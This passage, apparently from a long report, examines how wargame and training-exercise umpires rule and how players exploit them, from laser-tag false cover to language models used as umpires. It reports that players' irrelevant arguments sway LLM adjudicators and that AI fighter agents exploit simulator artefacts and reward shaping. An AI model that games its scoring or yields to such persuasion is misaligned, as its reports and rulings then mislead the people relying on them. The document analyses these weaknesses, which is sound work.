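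Umpires who read orders for intent also protect players from orders they did not quite mean. The forum's keynote speaker, the political scientist Reid Pauly, had studied the archives of Cold War games, in which players rarely used nuclear weapons. In one exception, a Red team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, but never got the chance to give the order. An audience member thought control should have asked the team whether to go ahead, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it.

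Umpires may mistakenly correct a move that was meant to be strange. If Red had crowded the boats together to draw Blue's aircraft away from a submarine, a staff officer who spread them out according to doctrine would have ruined the plan. Startin's staff can prevent this by asking Red, and they have two weeks to do it, while Pellegrino's cell has two hours.

### When nobody knows the answer

All four methods assume that somebody in the room knows roughly what would happen. Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the College, argued in a 2013 article, *Adjudication*, that this assumption fails when a game explores a new kind of problem. His conference notes from 2011 explain the reasoning at length.

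In a tactical battle, he wrote, umpires use physics and the statistics of past fighting to work out what could happen, then choose an outcome with dice or to suit the purpose of the game. His example of a new problem is information warfare during a regional nuclear conflict, and he put the number of such conflicts so far at about zero. The umpires therefore have to decide what could happen as well as what does. They also decide what each side learns about it, and they must guess how the players will respond if they want to steer the game towards the sponsor's questions.

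Downes-Martin saw no reason to think that umpires know enough to do this. The sponsor is paying for a game because nobody understands the problem, and the players are supposed to help explain it. If the umpires' advisers know more than the players, he asked, why aren't the advisers playing? He concluded that umpires in such games are the dominant players rather than impartial controllers, and that they make up the rules as they go "from a position of ignorance".

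At the forum, Sepinsky asked what happens to a fleet if the enemy destroys a constellation of satellites. Suppose Red does so in its first move. One umpire rules that Blue's ships cannot find targets for three days, and Red wins. Another rules that Blue switches to patrol aircraft within hours, and Red has wasted its move. Red's players made the same decision in both games, but the sponsor would receive opposite reports on the value of attacking satellites.

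Downes-Martin added that expertise may make matters worse. He cited research showing that experienced people tend to overestimate their control over events, and that the least competent quarter of people rate themselves well above average. He listed three conditions that accompany most scientific fraud: researchers who think they already know the answer, career pressure, and a field where nobody expects exact replication. He thought all three were likely in important wargames. This is a good reason to want evidence beyond the umpires' word, though it does not show that they cheat.

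The argument is strongest for the problems he had in mind, and much weaker for the Halsey groups' missile tables, which rest partly on tests of real weapons. But Pellegrino's doubts about the twenty bombers suggest that the argument also applies to some conventional battles. Modern navies have fought each other so rarely that an umpire's confidence about a large fleet battle may come mostly from training and earlier games.

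### Reviewing, explaining and recording

Startin told the forum that his command treats White as a player and has added checks for that reason. For example, a lead umpire reviews whether the staff made their rulings fairly and can defend them. A lead umpire can notice if Blue's submarine escaped detection in a storm while Red's did not, or if a colleague forgot that a squadron had already used its missiles. He is less likely to notice a mistake he would have made himself. If everyone in the cell, including him, believes that losing satellites paralyses a fleet, he will approve rulings based on that belief.

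Explaining rulings lets people outside the cell question them. Startin's staff aim to show players the assumptions and documents behind a result, so that a Blue officer who knows how his ships navigate without satellites can tell the staff. Explanations also make defeat easier to accept. Weuve and colleagues quote an earlier book in which Peter Perla wrote that players who know the likely range of outcomes are less inclined to see an improbable one as a "dastardly plot of the control team".

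In a game with hidden information, though, a full explanation can give away the enemy's secrets. If Blue's strike failed because Red had moved its launchers the night before, explaining the failure would reveal the move to Blue. The umpire can write the reason down immediately but may have to keep it from the players until the game ends.

Without that written record, a ruling can become the undocumented hand waving that Weuve and colleagues warn about, where umpires let something happen that breaks the rules and lose track of the assumptions that would have justified it. Suppose Blue's fighters need a tanker that is six hours away, but the next move starts in ten minutes, so an umpire lets them refuel anyway. Blue wins the air battle, and two moves later it lands troops under those fighters' protection. An analyst who reads only the results may report that Blue has enough tankers. *Wargame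 Pathologies* recommends recording the major assumptions behind each assessment, and *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) recommends the same for AI systems that act as judges. A note that the umpire ignored the tanker's position to save time would take a few seconds to write, and the analyst could then discount the results that depended on the refueling.

Senior people can also change the rules from outside the cell. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) recalls a retired three-star officer who redesigned a game while leading one of its teams and seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it. Downes-Martin advises the game director to object, explain the likely harm, and insist on recording who asked for the change and its effects. If the director's own superiors then order the change, the director makes it.

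These safeguards don't reduce the umpires' power, but they let other people see how the umpires used it. Downes-Martin wanted analysts to go further and study umpires as they study players, by asking what they believed and why they ruled as they did. In a 2009 nuclear game at the College, analysts had compared the message each team meant to send by its actions with the message the other team received. They did not collect the same information from the umpires, though Downes-Martin thought it would be easy to add. With such data, the sponsor of the satellite game would at least learn that Red's victory depended on one umpire's opinion about patrol aircraft.

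### Playing the umpire

If the umpire is the dominant player, an ambitious team has good reason to play against the umpire. Pellegrino said the cell tries to make adjudication as transparent as possible so that players fight each other and not the adjudication. If Blue wins because it worked out what the umpire likes, the game no longer tests Blue's decisions against Red's.

Persuasion is the more obvious way to do this. Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School warned that a group adjudicating by consensus needs a strong facilitator to stop the "loudest voice in the room" from deciding the result. Rank and confidence can have the same effect as volume. A player can also argue within a written order, for example by describing a strike as a complete surprise and adding that the enemy's radars will be down for maintenance. A hurried umpire may accept these claims along with the order.

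A team can also tailor its orders to what the umpire rewards without ever speaking to him. Suppose Blue notices after two moves that attacks combining ships, aircraft and cyber operations do well, and starts adding a token cyber attack to every order. This breaks no rule, and an observer might wrongly conclude that Blue had learned to coordinate its forces. The forum's speakers reported a lot of arguing with umpires but no documented case of this tactic, which would be hard to spot because the orders look like good practice.

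The College makes it harder for players to lobby umpires by keeping the two groups apart, and they may never meet during a game. This separation also adds to the suspicion that Pellegrino described. Open tables reduce suspicion but let players search for weaknesses such as the one in the spotting table. The College seems to accept some distrust in its large expert games and some searching for weaknesses in the Halsey games, where both sides can search.

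### Language models as umpires

Several organisations have recently tried using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to relieve overworked umpires. In September 2025, War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, published an account by Thomas Spahr and two colleagues of a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Student teams submitted written plans, usually five to ten pages long. Instructors loaded the plans and the course material into a model, and used it to find where the plans collided and recommend an outcome. In large battles, the instructors decided who won and used the model to work out the losses. One output described a failed southern landing in which two amphibious brigades lost about 70 percent of their strength.

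The model sometimes invented facts, so the instructors checked and edited its reports. They judged the trial a success, mainly because students could concentrate on planning instead of learning rules. However, they did not compare the model's rulings with those of independent experts. They let the model choose its own criteria, and it favoured plans that balanced risk against decisiveness, combined several kinds of forces and involved allies, which is roughly what the course teaches. A student who noticed this could get better results by mentioning allies more often.

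*From Strategy to Code* (2025), by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, describes a November 2025 experiment that gave a model more independence. At first, the model ran an entire wargame alone. It produced a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". When people joined the game, it explained the rules well but applied them less accurately. In the last phase, the staff rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the model followed them much better. A model can evidently produce a convincing account of a battle while getting the procedure wrong, so players who see only the account may not notice the error.

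One comparison with human experts looks very favourable. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports a test of a system called SANDKASTEN-I on 500 decisions from 25 historical wargames. The system's agreement with three human umpires averaged 0.89 on kappa, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with one another ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. If two umpires each allowed half of all moves, they would agree on half of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.89 would mean they agreed on about 94 percent. The system made more than 200 rulings an hour, while a person made 15 to 22.

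At that speed, a model could process Global 14B's orders in a little over three hours, and several copies could meet the College's deadline. But high agreement on ordinary moves is little evidence of how the model would handle exploits, which are rare and which human umpires also miss. On Downes-Martin's new problems, agreement might only mean that the model has learned to reproduce the experts' guesses.

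Players can also persuade models, and the best measurements of this come from a role-playing game. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to decide whether a player's action needed a dice roll or succeeded automatically. Human game masters had checked the correct answers. The player described the same action in different ways. For example, the player might simply say "I try to climb the wall", claim expertise, or make the irrelevant argument that the bricks' rough edges will make the climb easy.

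When an action needed a roll, the models wrongly let it succeed without one 3.6 percent of the time on average if the player only described the action. A claim of expertise raised this to 9.6 percent and a bad argument to 17 percent. GPT-5.4 did worst, going from 8 percent to 43 percent. Almost all the errors favoured the player, since the models demanded an unnecessary roll in fewer than one case in a thousand. The rates depended heavily on which AI had written the scenarios and the players' lines, so they don't predict how often a real player would succeed. They do suggest that some models will accept a weak reason because it sounds like a reason, which would be a problem in debate-style games, where the umpire asks for reasons in order to expose weak moves.

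It is also not clear that models can reliably interpret players' intent. Startin said in 2022 that his command had found no satisfactory tool for this, and he hoped that AI would eventually help. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), nine experienced players tried a system in which one model ran a role-playing game and another rejected illegal moves. They generally approved of the rejections, but most said that the model running the game often misunderstood what they intended. Such a system might block a forbidden move but still misunderstand what a player intended with the fishing boats.

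A different design leaves the physics to conventional software. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory that works for the US military, describes connecting language models to AFSIM, an established simulator of weapons and battles. According to SIGNAL, the laboratory hopes that leaders will consult the result instead of arguing from decades of experience. Using a simulator for the physics should stop a player from gaining extra missile range through argument, though someone must still turn the player's plan into inputs, and the simulator may have gaps of its own.

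Epstein, whose main interest is how models grade other AI systems, measured how much the umpiring method matters. He took 378 player actions from nine games and had different umpires rule on them again with the same dice rolls. In these games, players state their own odds of success. The written rules convert those odds into a target number, then add to the roll for each advantage the player lists and subtract for each drawback. One player claimed a 60 percent chance and rolled 10 on a twenty-sided die. The rules set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so it failed.

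The written rules are easy to exploit. A player who claimed a 90 percent chance and listed three more advantages than drawbacks would fail only on a roll of 1. Nobody did so, because the players followed a fixed script. The claimed odds had much less influence on models that judged freely than on semi-rigid ones, which started from the rules and adjusted them. But free adjudication was also less consistent. When Epstein ran the same model twice, 14 to 16 percent of its results changed under free adjudication, compared with 3 to 6 percent under semi-rigid. A player would therefore gain less from exaggerating under free adjudication than under semi-rigid, but would gain more from asking for a second ruling.

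Epstein also tried a panel of four models that could answer "not sure". None of them did so in 1,511 rulings, and disagreements among the models did not predict which results would differ from those under the rules. The panel changed 40 of the 378 results, but in both directions, so successes rose only from 271 to 279, and an auditor who checked only the success rate would have thought the umpires were interchangeable.

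The experiment offers a way to measure how dominant an umpire is, but it cannot show which umpire was right because there were no human rulings to compare with. One of the original games' conclusions, that the actors would adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every umpire's first run, and only one repeat run overturned it, in one game. Another conclusion, about whether the next generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in six games under the written rules and in all nine under the panel, and the result changed whenever Epstein reran the same model.

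## Training exercises: playing the simulator, and the after-action review

Field exercises use real soldiers, vehicles and radios, and simulate only the gunfire. Their umpires can't sort written orders in one room, as the Naval War College's cell does, because hundreds of people may be shooting at once while trying to stay hidden. Armies used to send umpires out with the troops to judge whose shots had hit. Actkinson (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System*, a report for the US Army Research Institute, writes that soldiers tended not to accept these decisions because they were subjective. In the 1970s the institute developed stricter methods, in which controllers assessed casualties immediately by fixed rules. Units fought better afterwards, but the methods needed too many controllers and radios for any unit larger than a company, which has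 perhaps 150 soldiers.

The Army then used lasers for most of the umpiring. It tested the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES) in 1978 and three years later opened the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert. GAO's *National Training Center's Potential Has Not Been Realized* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, describes 14 days of mock battle there against a resident force of about 1,500, which fought in the style of a Soviet regiment. An officer who later ran the centre's operations called the lasers "a revolutionary step", according to *Army Wants to Finally Replace Decades-Old MILES Gear* (2021). The lasers, fitted to every rifle, made casualties quick and consistent to assess, but the system was rigid and made errors that soldiers could learn.

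### Where a laser differs from a bullet

Each weapon carries a small laser transmitter. When a soldier fires a blank, the transmitter sends out a coded beam, and if detectors on an enemy's harness or helmet pick it up, an alarm sounds. The code identifies the weapon, so an observer can check what hit a vehicle. In the National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2025), 27 stands for a rifle or light machine gun, 16 for the gun of an M1 tank, and 07 for a TOW anti-tank missile. A hit may destroy a vehicle or disable only its movement, weapons or radios. A "killed" soldier's rifle stops working until he pairs it with a harness again.

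Soldiers distinguish cover, which stops bullets, from concealment, which only hides them. A bush is normally concealment, but the trade publisher Mönch notes that it works as cover in laser-based exercises because the beam can't pass through leaves or grass. A soldier behind a bush therefore survives shots that would kill him in combat, and he may learn to rely on bushes for protection. His opponent learns not to bother shooting through them.

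*Embedded Live, Force-on-Force Training for Infantry Soldiers*, a set of slides by Surdu, a retired Army colonel, lists several things the laser equipment can't simulate, including firing through foliage and aiming ahead of a moving target. A rifle bullet takes about 0.4 seconds to travel 300 metres. A man running across the shooter's front at 5 metres a second covers 2 metres in that time, so the shooter should aim 2 metres ahead of him. But a laser arrives almost instantly, so a soldier who does this in training misses, and has to aim straight at the runner to hit him. Surdu calls this "negative training" because practice makes the soldier worse at the real task.

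The 1978 trial found faults in the detectors too. A heavy battery pack pulled the helmet backwards, so a shot to the face might not register. Sunlight flashing off the detector lenses gave away soldiers at 1,500 metres or more, including some who had hidden well.

About 210 soldiers took part in that trial, and most liked the system. Actkinson reports that 80 percent thought it gave good training in the use of terrain to a great or very great extent. Yet 45 percent said it also gave improper training in the use of terrain to the same extent, so at least a quarter must have said both. The questionnaire didn't cover their reasons, although the foliage problem would explain the negative ratings. The five commanders and staff officers who rated the system saw very little improper training. They may have been right, but they had also spent less time taking cover behind foliage.

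### False cover

The US Department of Energy's guard forces train with similar equipment. The department's *Rules of Engagement for Exercise Players* defines false cover as anything, such as a bush, that stops the laser but would not stop a bullet. If someone is firing at a player behind false cover, the controller tells the player so. The player must move away at once, or the controller declares him dead.

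With this rule, the controller doesn't have to guess what the player intended. The player may be exploiting the laser, or he may be hiding sensibly with no idea that anyone has seen him. In a real fight, he would find out when bullets came through the leaves. The controller gives him that missing information, and his response then shows which he was doing. The rule would have been harder to apply to the NAVTAG officer, because he had too much information and a controller can't take it back.

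Other abuses are more clearly intentional. Under the same rules, controllers must remove players who deliberately cover their sensors or take off the headbands that hold them. In the 1980s, "dead" soldiers could come back to life by restarting their equipment, according to the U.S. Army's *Co. A, 5-20 preps equipment with MILES*. The early kit also did not record who had shot whom, so there was little evidence to contradict a soldier who denied being hit.

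A subtler exploit involves guided missiles. The crew of a missile launcher must keep its sight on the target until the missile arrives, which can take more than ten seconds at long range, and the launcher needs clear space in front of it. The laser that simulates the missile needs neither tracking nor clear space, so a crew could park behind a bank of earth with only the transmitter showing, fire, and drop out of sight before a real missile would have travelled halfway. The National Training Center calls its ban on this the "berm rule". A crew that doesn't act out the tracking is cheating and loses its vehicle and all the ammunition in it.

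The Army would prefer to replace the laser. Brigadier General William Glaser told a conference that senior leaders had instructed his team not to buy "new versions of old technology", according to NTSA (2023), the training industry's association. One alternative, geo-pairing, uses each weapon's position and direction and a digital map to calculate where a shot would go, so a bush would no longer stop it. But Shephard Media (2023) points out that even a very detailed map is unlikely to include a freshly dug foxhole. Soldiers who dug in would get no protection, and they might reasonably stop digging. As with the tournament rules that Lenat faced in 1982, the fix introduces a new error, which the trainers have to find before the trainees do.

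### What the observers decide

Even with the lasers, the centre needed human observers. It had 126 in the mid-1980s, and its current rules require at least one trained observer with every company. These observer-controllers coach the unit as well as umpiring it. They attend its planning and rehearsals, so when a platoon walks into an ambush, they know what it was trying to do, which a sensor can't record.

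They also rule on whatever the lasers can't simulate. Some sniper rifles, for example, have no transmitter, so the sniper points out a target to an observer, a teammate fires a single blank, and a second observer near the target decides the result. The target must be within 80 percent of the rifle's maximum effective range, to allow for wind and other conditions. A soldier who wants to kill a sleeping enemy silently must first show an observer a suitable weapon, then creep to within five metres. If he succeeds, the observer wakes the victim and tells him he is dead.

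Observers can also overrule the equipment. If a column drives into a simulated minefield and loses several vehicles, the senior observer may keep the first ones dead and revive those behind. Presumably the drivers at the back would have stopped if they had seen a real explosion, so this override corrects an artefact of the simulation. Other overrides are meant to give people more training. An observer may give an officer or sergeant a second life, so that a commander who dies in the first ten minutes can still practise for the remaining hours, and the head of the operations group can bring back whole units.

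The Department of Energy gives its controllers much less freedom. They are to rely on the equipment to determine kills whenever possible, and may revive a player only with "overwhelming evidence" that the kill was invalid. Its exercises test whether guards can protect a site, and reviving a guard for more practice would spoil the test. The Army wanted its centre to provide both training and testing. It told Congress that the data would help to train its units and measure how effective they and their weapons were. Each revival makes that measurement harder, much as refloating the fleet did in Millennium Challenge.

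### When cadets stop acting as officers

Anders Frank studied a different way that players come to exploit a game, among officer cadets who played computer wargames as part of their education. His doctoral thesis at KTH in Stockholm, *Gamer Mode* (Frank, 2015), starts from the fact that a game is both a set of rules and a fiction. Players may attend to either or both. In gamer mode, a learner concentrates on the rules and tries to win by any means.

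His earlier paper, *Unexpected game calculations in educational wargaming* (2011), examines one thing that can cause this. Cadets in a course on war science played a commercial strategy game that sometimes produced battle results they found unrealistic. They responded in different ways, and the danger was that some would reject the idea that the game portrayed war accurately and treat it as a contest with a machine.

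Suppose a cadet sends a strong tank battalion against a weak infantry company and loses. He might look for something he overlooked, such as woods that hid the infantry. Or he might decide that the game overrates infantry and choose only infantry for the rest of the afternoon. His results could well improve, and grading him on winning would encourage him to continue. He would then resemble the unsportsmanlike player that Weuve and colleagues describe, although he started out conscientious.

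This gives instructors a reason to discuss unexpected results as soon as they appear. If a result is an artefact, the instructor can say so, and the cadet can ignore it without dismissing the rest of the game. If it is realistic, the cadet's disbelief is worth discussing. But the unexpected results arose in the ordinary course of play, so the study is better evidence that such results can change a cadet's attitude than of how often they do.

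Soldiers with high morale may still be in gamer mode. Actkinson describes an infantryman in the 1978 trial who, as the last survivor of his squad, picked up its missile launcher, worked his way into position and "killed" a tank. Another unit complained about having to go back to barracks after two weeks in the field. These soldiers may have been taking the battle seriously or enjoying a game of laser tag, and an observer would have to ask them to find out.

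### The after-action review

The Army usually questions soldiers in the after-action review, a structured discussion that the unit holds soon after a battle. The review is needed partly because nobody has seen the whole fight. *Engagement Simulation*, an article on the Army's field-training methods, points out that the trainer is trying to watch many men who are each trying to be invisible. Each man knows only his own part of the fight.

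A hypothetical attack shows how the review works. A platoon has orders to take a hill at dawn. One squad is to fire from a ridge while two others, with 18 men in total, attack from the left. The platoon takes the hill but loses nine of the attackers.

The first step is to assemble the record. In the 1980s, the centre recorded radio traffic, filmed the battle with one camera on a mountain and eight mobile ones, and logged the laser signals, and the observers added their notes. For the platoon, the record includes the time of each radio message, the tracks of the three squads, and about 200 shots that an enemy machine gun fired without hitting anyone.

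The platoon then goes over what was meant to happen. The leader explains that the attackers were to wait until the squad on the ridge was ready. They do this before discussing the result, because otherwise people tend to remember a plan that fits what they did. An observer who attended the rehearsal can correct anyone who does.

Next, the soldiers establish what happened. The attackers left 12 minutes early and lost nine men in the open. The other nine lay behind a row of bushes for four minutes while the machine gun fired at them, then ran to the top.

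The fourth step is to ask why. The leader had heard a broken radio message and taken it to mean that the ridge was ready. The nine men survived because leaves had blocked the laser. Without this step, the platoon might conclude that nine determined men can take a defended hill, the sort of false lesson Meckel worried the Prussian tables would teach.

Finally, the platoon decides that in future the attackers will not move until the squad on the ridge has repeated an agreed word by radio, with a coloured flare as a backup. The platoon discounts its success at the top of the hill as an artefact of the exercise, and a controller will watch the bushes next time.

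The quality of a review depends on the accuracy of the record. GAO found that the centre's system lost track of vehicles in valleys and trenches, missed some hits and displayed some working vehicles as destroyed. An Army evaluation concluded that the digital tapes had "negligible analytical value". Observers could still use parts of the data in reviews, because they had been there and could tell when the screen was wrong. An analyst who tried to compare hundreds of battles from the tapes alone had no first-hand knowledge to check them against.

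The auditors also found that units in 1985 had trouble in many of the same areas as units in 1981. Each unit may still have learned from its own reviews. In 1981 the Army had made its Combined Arms Center responsible for drawing lessons from the exercises, but the Army as a whole still had no system for working out why the same mistakes recurred and correcting them. At the time of the audit, the Army was setting up a Center for Army Lessons Learned to do this more systematically.

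### Candour and punishment

The platoon leader in the example has to admit in front of his soldiers that he acted on a message he had not understood. He will be more willing to do so if the admission can't damage his career. The centre's planners worried from the beginning that it would be used to test battalion commanders instead of to find and correct weaknesses in training.

Evidence from the Army's home bases suggests that they were right to worry. GAO's *Evaluations of Units' Proficiency Are Not Always Reliable* (1991) examined the formal evaluations that fed into reports on whether units were ready for war. Evaluators often discussed a unit's weaknesses informally but left them out of the written evaluation, which superiors would use to judge the unit. GAO compared the reports of seven battalions with their performance at the Army's combat training centres, and all seven did worse than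 the reports implied. These omissions were probably not the only cause, because training at home was also less realistic.

Exercises that separate review from punishment still punish cheating. At the National Training Center, observers impose penalties during the battle and report suspected cheating through the unit's chain of command and their own. The Department of Energy removes deliberate offenders from the exercise and refers them to management, but leaves disagreements about rulings for the after-action review.

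A soldier who admits in the review that he knew the bush would stop the laser is giving the trainers valuable information about a flaw in their equipment, but he is also confessing to exploiting it. If the confession gets him into trouble, the next soldier will say that he was only hiding. The false-cover rule lets the controller settle the matter on the spot by making the soldier move or declaring him dead. The trainers then don't need to punish him again, and can ask him how he found the trick and who else uses it.

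### How well reviews work

Two meta-analyses found that debriefs, the more general name for such reviews, improve performance. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants and found an average improvement of 0.67 standard deviations over a control condition. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed person did better than about 75 percent of people who had no debrief. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.79.

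These are large effects for a method that mainly takes time. But the averages cover many kinds of debrief, in medicine and other fields as well as the armed forces, so they can't be used to predict what a particular review at Fort Irwin will achieve. The Army's early evidence is harder to interpret because the training methods that preceded MILES combined reviews with immediate feedback on hits, and either could have produced the improvement that Actkinson mentions.

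In any study that measures improvement inside a simulator, scores can also rise because people learn to exploit the simulator. If the platoon's review had ended with advice to stay close to the bushes, its casualties in the next exercise would have fallen, and a researcher counting casualties would have recorded a successful debrief. The effect sizes measure improvement at whatever the study scored, so someone who knows the real task still has to check that the score rewards the right thing.

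### Stopping the game

Players also have to know where the exercise ends. Weuve and colleagues use the historian Johan Huizinga's term "magic circle" for the place and time a game creates, where the game's own rules give actions their meaning. Inside the circle, pointing a rifle at a colleague and pulling the trigger is good training. Live exercises have to mark the edge of the circle physically, because real vehicles and people keep crossing it.

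The Department of Energy bans live ammunition, has controllers search players and vehicles before an exercise starts, and uses orange magazines for blanks. Yellow tape on the aerial can mark a vehicle that is not taking part. At Fort Irwin, each mock town may have one building that visiting troops are not allowed to search. It has a marker panel outside, and nobody may use it to store weapons that are in play. Such markings work only if players accept that some of what they meet is real. Some AI models failed to do this when they mistook real systems for simulated ones.

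Some actions are too dangerous to perform even with blanks. A guard who wants to block a road with his car describes the roadblock to a controller, who decides whether it would have worked. At Fort Irwin, soldiers who meet at very short range point their rifles at the ground, fire once and say "safety kill", and an observer decides who died. A tank commander in the same situation crosses his arms in front of his face while his gunner turns the turret away.

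The simulator itself can be dangerous. In the 1978 trial, a training launcher for the TOW missile used a small explosive charge to imitate the flash of firing, and sometimes the charge failed to go off. Crews had learned to make a real launcher safe by pressing a disarm switch. On the training launcher, that switch could set off the charge, and one soldier who pressed it suffered second- and third-degree burns. The training launcher had a separate safety catch, but Actkinson thought that soldiers under pressure would forget it and press the disarm switch out of habit. He recommended changing the equipment instead of relying on retraining.

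In Department of Energy exercises, anyone who sees a serious danger may call "EXERCISE FREEZE" aloud and by radio, and every player must then stop moving, shooting and talking. Only the test director or a deputy can restart play, with the words "RESUME EXERCISE". It makes sense for stopping to be easier than restarting, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while waiting for permission to report a real injury could be fatal.

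Controllers can also call an administrative hold, to fix a problem or introduce something that the players can't simulate. An attacker could use the pause to look around, count the defenders and plan his next move with his team. The rules therefore forbid tactical talk, radio calls and "undue observation" during a hold, and call such behaviour "gaming". A controller resets the harness of any player shot during the hold, and that player carries on as if nothing had happened.

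## AI fighter pilots: from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

In August 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had developed AI agents to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in dogfights, which are close-range battles between aircraft. Unlike the Army's field exercises, the contest simulated the vehicles as well as the gunfire. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DARPA meant the contest as preparation for letting AI fly a real jet, so its engineers later had to find out how much of this skill would carry over to a real aircraft.

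### Scoring a dogfight

The research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL built the simulator around JSBSim, open-source software that models how an aircraft flies. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own account, describes teams ranging from Lockheed Martin and the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) to small companies such as Heron Systems. The teams had less than a year. They competed first against agents written by APL, then against each other.

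The simulator calculated damage from the aircraft's positions and headings instead of simulating bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built Lockheed's agent, explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) that an aircraft took damage whenever it was 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its opponent and within about one degree of where the opponent's nose pointed. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500, so an aircraft took damage four times as fast at 1,000 feet (0.8 per second) as at 2,500 feet (0.2 per second). An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

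An untrained agent almost never points its nose within one degree of an opponent, so it almost never scores and has little to learn from. Developers can help through reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for useful steps, such as turning towards the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour that the developers did not intend or that goes against the spirit of the game.

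Lockheed trained three flying programs and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. It rewarded one of the three for getting behind the opponent, where fighter pilots prefer to be, and penalized it for coming too close from there. For the other two, the "shooters", Lockheed removed the reward for position and rewarded pointing at the opponent from any direction. The shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

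### Head-on attacks

Heron's agent beat Lockheed's 16–4 in the final. DeMay and colleagues say the key to its success was its aggressive, accurate gun attacks from the front. The agent then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, and made most of its kills as the two aircraft first met. Colin Price, a Navy squadron commander writing in The War Zone, counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by Banger.

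Price explains that training rules forbid pilots to fire guns head-on, because two aircraft pointing at each other may collide. He estimates that such a pass leaves about three seconds to aim. If the aircraft cross the simulator's whole gun zone in that time, they are closing at more than 800 feet per second and would collide about 0.6 seconds after reaching 500 feet. Pilots can't practise the shot, so most wouldn't think of using it in combat. Price thought a human would probably miss anyway.

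Heron's agent therefore broke a norm of real flying, but it did not cheat, because the rule protects crews in peacetime practice and nobody can die in a simulated collision. The rule still put Banger at a disadvantage, because it had kept him from practising the attack or a defence against it. After four defeats he said that "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working", according to The Next Web (2020). He flew the fifth fight differently and survived the first few passes before losing. A few days of practice against the agent would have shown whether he could have learned to match it.

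The attack was also partly a sound tactic. Keeping a gun aimed at a fast-approaching aircraft takes real skill, and Price was fairly confident that AI could take a valid missile shot faster than he could. GTRI, whose own agent had been eliminated, saw the attacks as a sign of how capable Heron's agent had become through its own learning.

But the scoring made the attack look safer than it is. Pope and colleagues list only gunfire and low flying as ways to lose health, and the rewards for Lockheed's shooters included no penalty for nearly hitting the opponent. An air force might accept the risk of collision for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, but it would be unlikely to accept it for an F-16 with a pilot aboard. The guns also did damage instantly, like the Army's training lasers. That matters little head-on, because the target barely moves across the line of fire, but it would make the shots that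 Lockheed's agent also took from the side more effective than real gunfire.

One artefact of the simulation favoured Banger, who fought in a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the acceleration of a tight turn. In the last fight, both aircraft turned for a long time at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. Holding 9 g is tiring, and Price once went home and took a nap after doing it for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge.

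### Exact information

The simulator updated each agent fifty times per simulated second with the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and the opponent's remaining health. This was an artefact of the simulation, since no real fighter has such data about an enemy. APL gave Banger a display meant to show equivalent information, but he still had to read it while flying. Aviation Today (2020) reports that Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called the agent's aim "superhuman" but warned that such perfect information never exists in real combat.

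The head-on attack probably depended on this information. Suppose a sensor reports an opponent's position a tenth of a second late while the opponent crosses in front at 500 feet per second. The reported position is off by 50 feet, which at a distance of 2,000 feet is an error of 1.4 degrees. That is enough to miss under the simulator's one-degree rule unless the agent corrects for the delay.

Every agent had the same data, so exact information cannot explain why Heron beat the others. Heron was not the only agent to beat a human, since Lockheed's agent beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. But both agents won in the same simulator, so a flaw in it could have helped both. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, remarked that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" and said that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that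 nobody had considered.

Lockheed had already found that a small change in equipment could alter a fight's result. When the team moved its agent to a different type of graphics processor, the same inputs produced outputs that differed by roughly a millionth. These differences built up 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team then retrained the agent with fewer decimal places. One fight in such a simulator, or even five, is weak evidence of skill. Lockheed used more to choose its final agent, running 100 fights against each of three opponents.

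### Turning rules into limits

DARPA next moved to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 also known as VISTA, which the Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to Defense News (2024), the agents that had won in simulation had not yet learned to follow combat training rules or the safety guidelines that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

A developer can turn a rule into a penalty in the agent's score, as Lockheed had done with the 1,000-foot floor. The penalty rose from almost nothing at 1,400 feet to nearly its full value at 1,200, which encouraged the agent to pull up before the limit. Lockheed's first version still lost five of its 300 test fights by flying too low, while the version that entered the final lost none that way. But a penalty only makes a breach less likely, so a real aircraft also needs something outside the agent that can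 stop it from breaking the rule.

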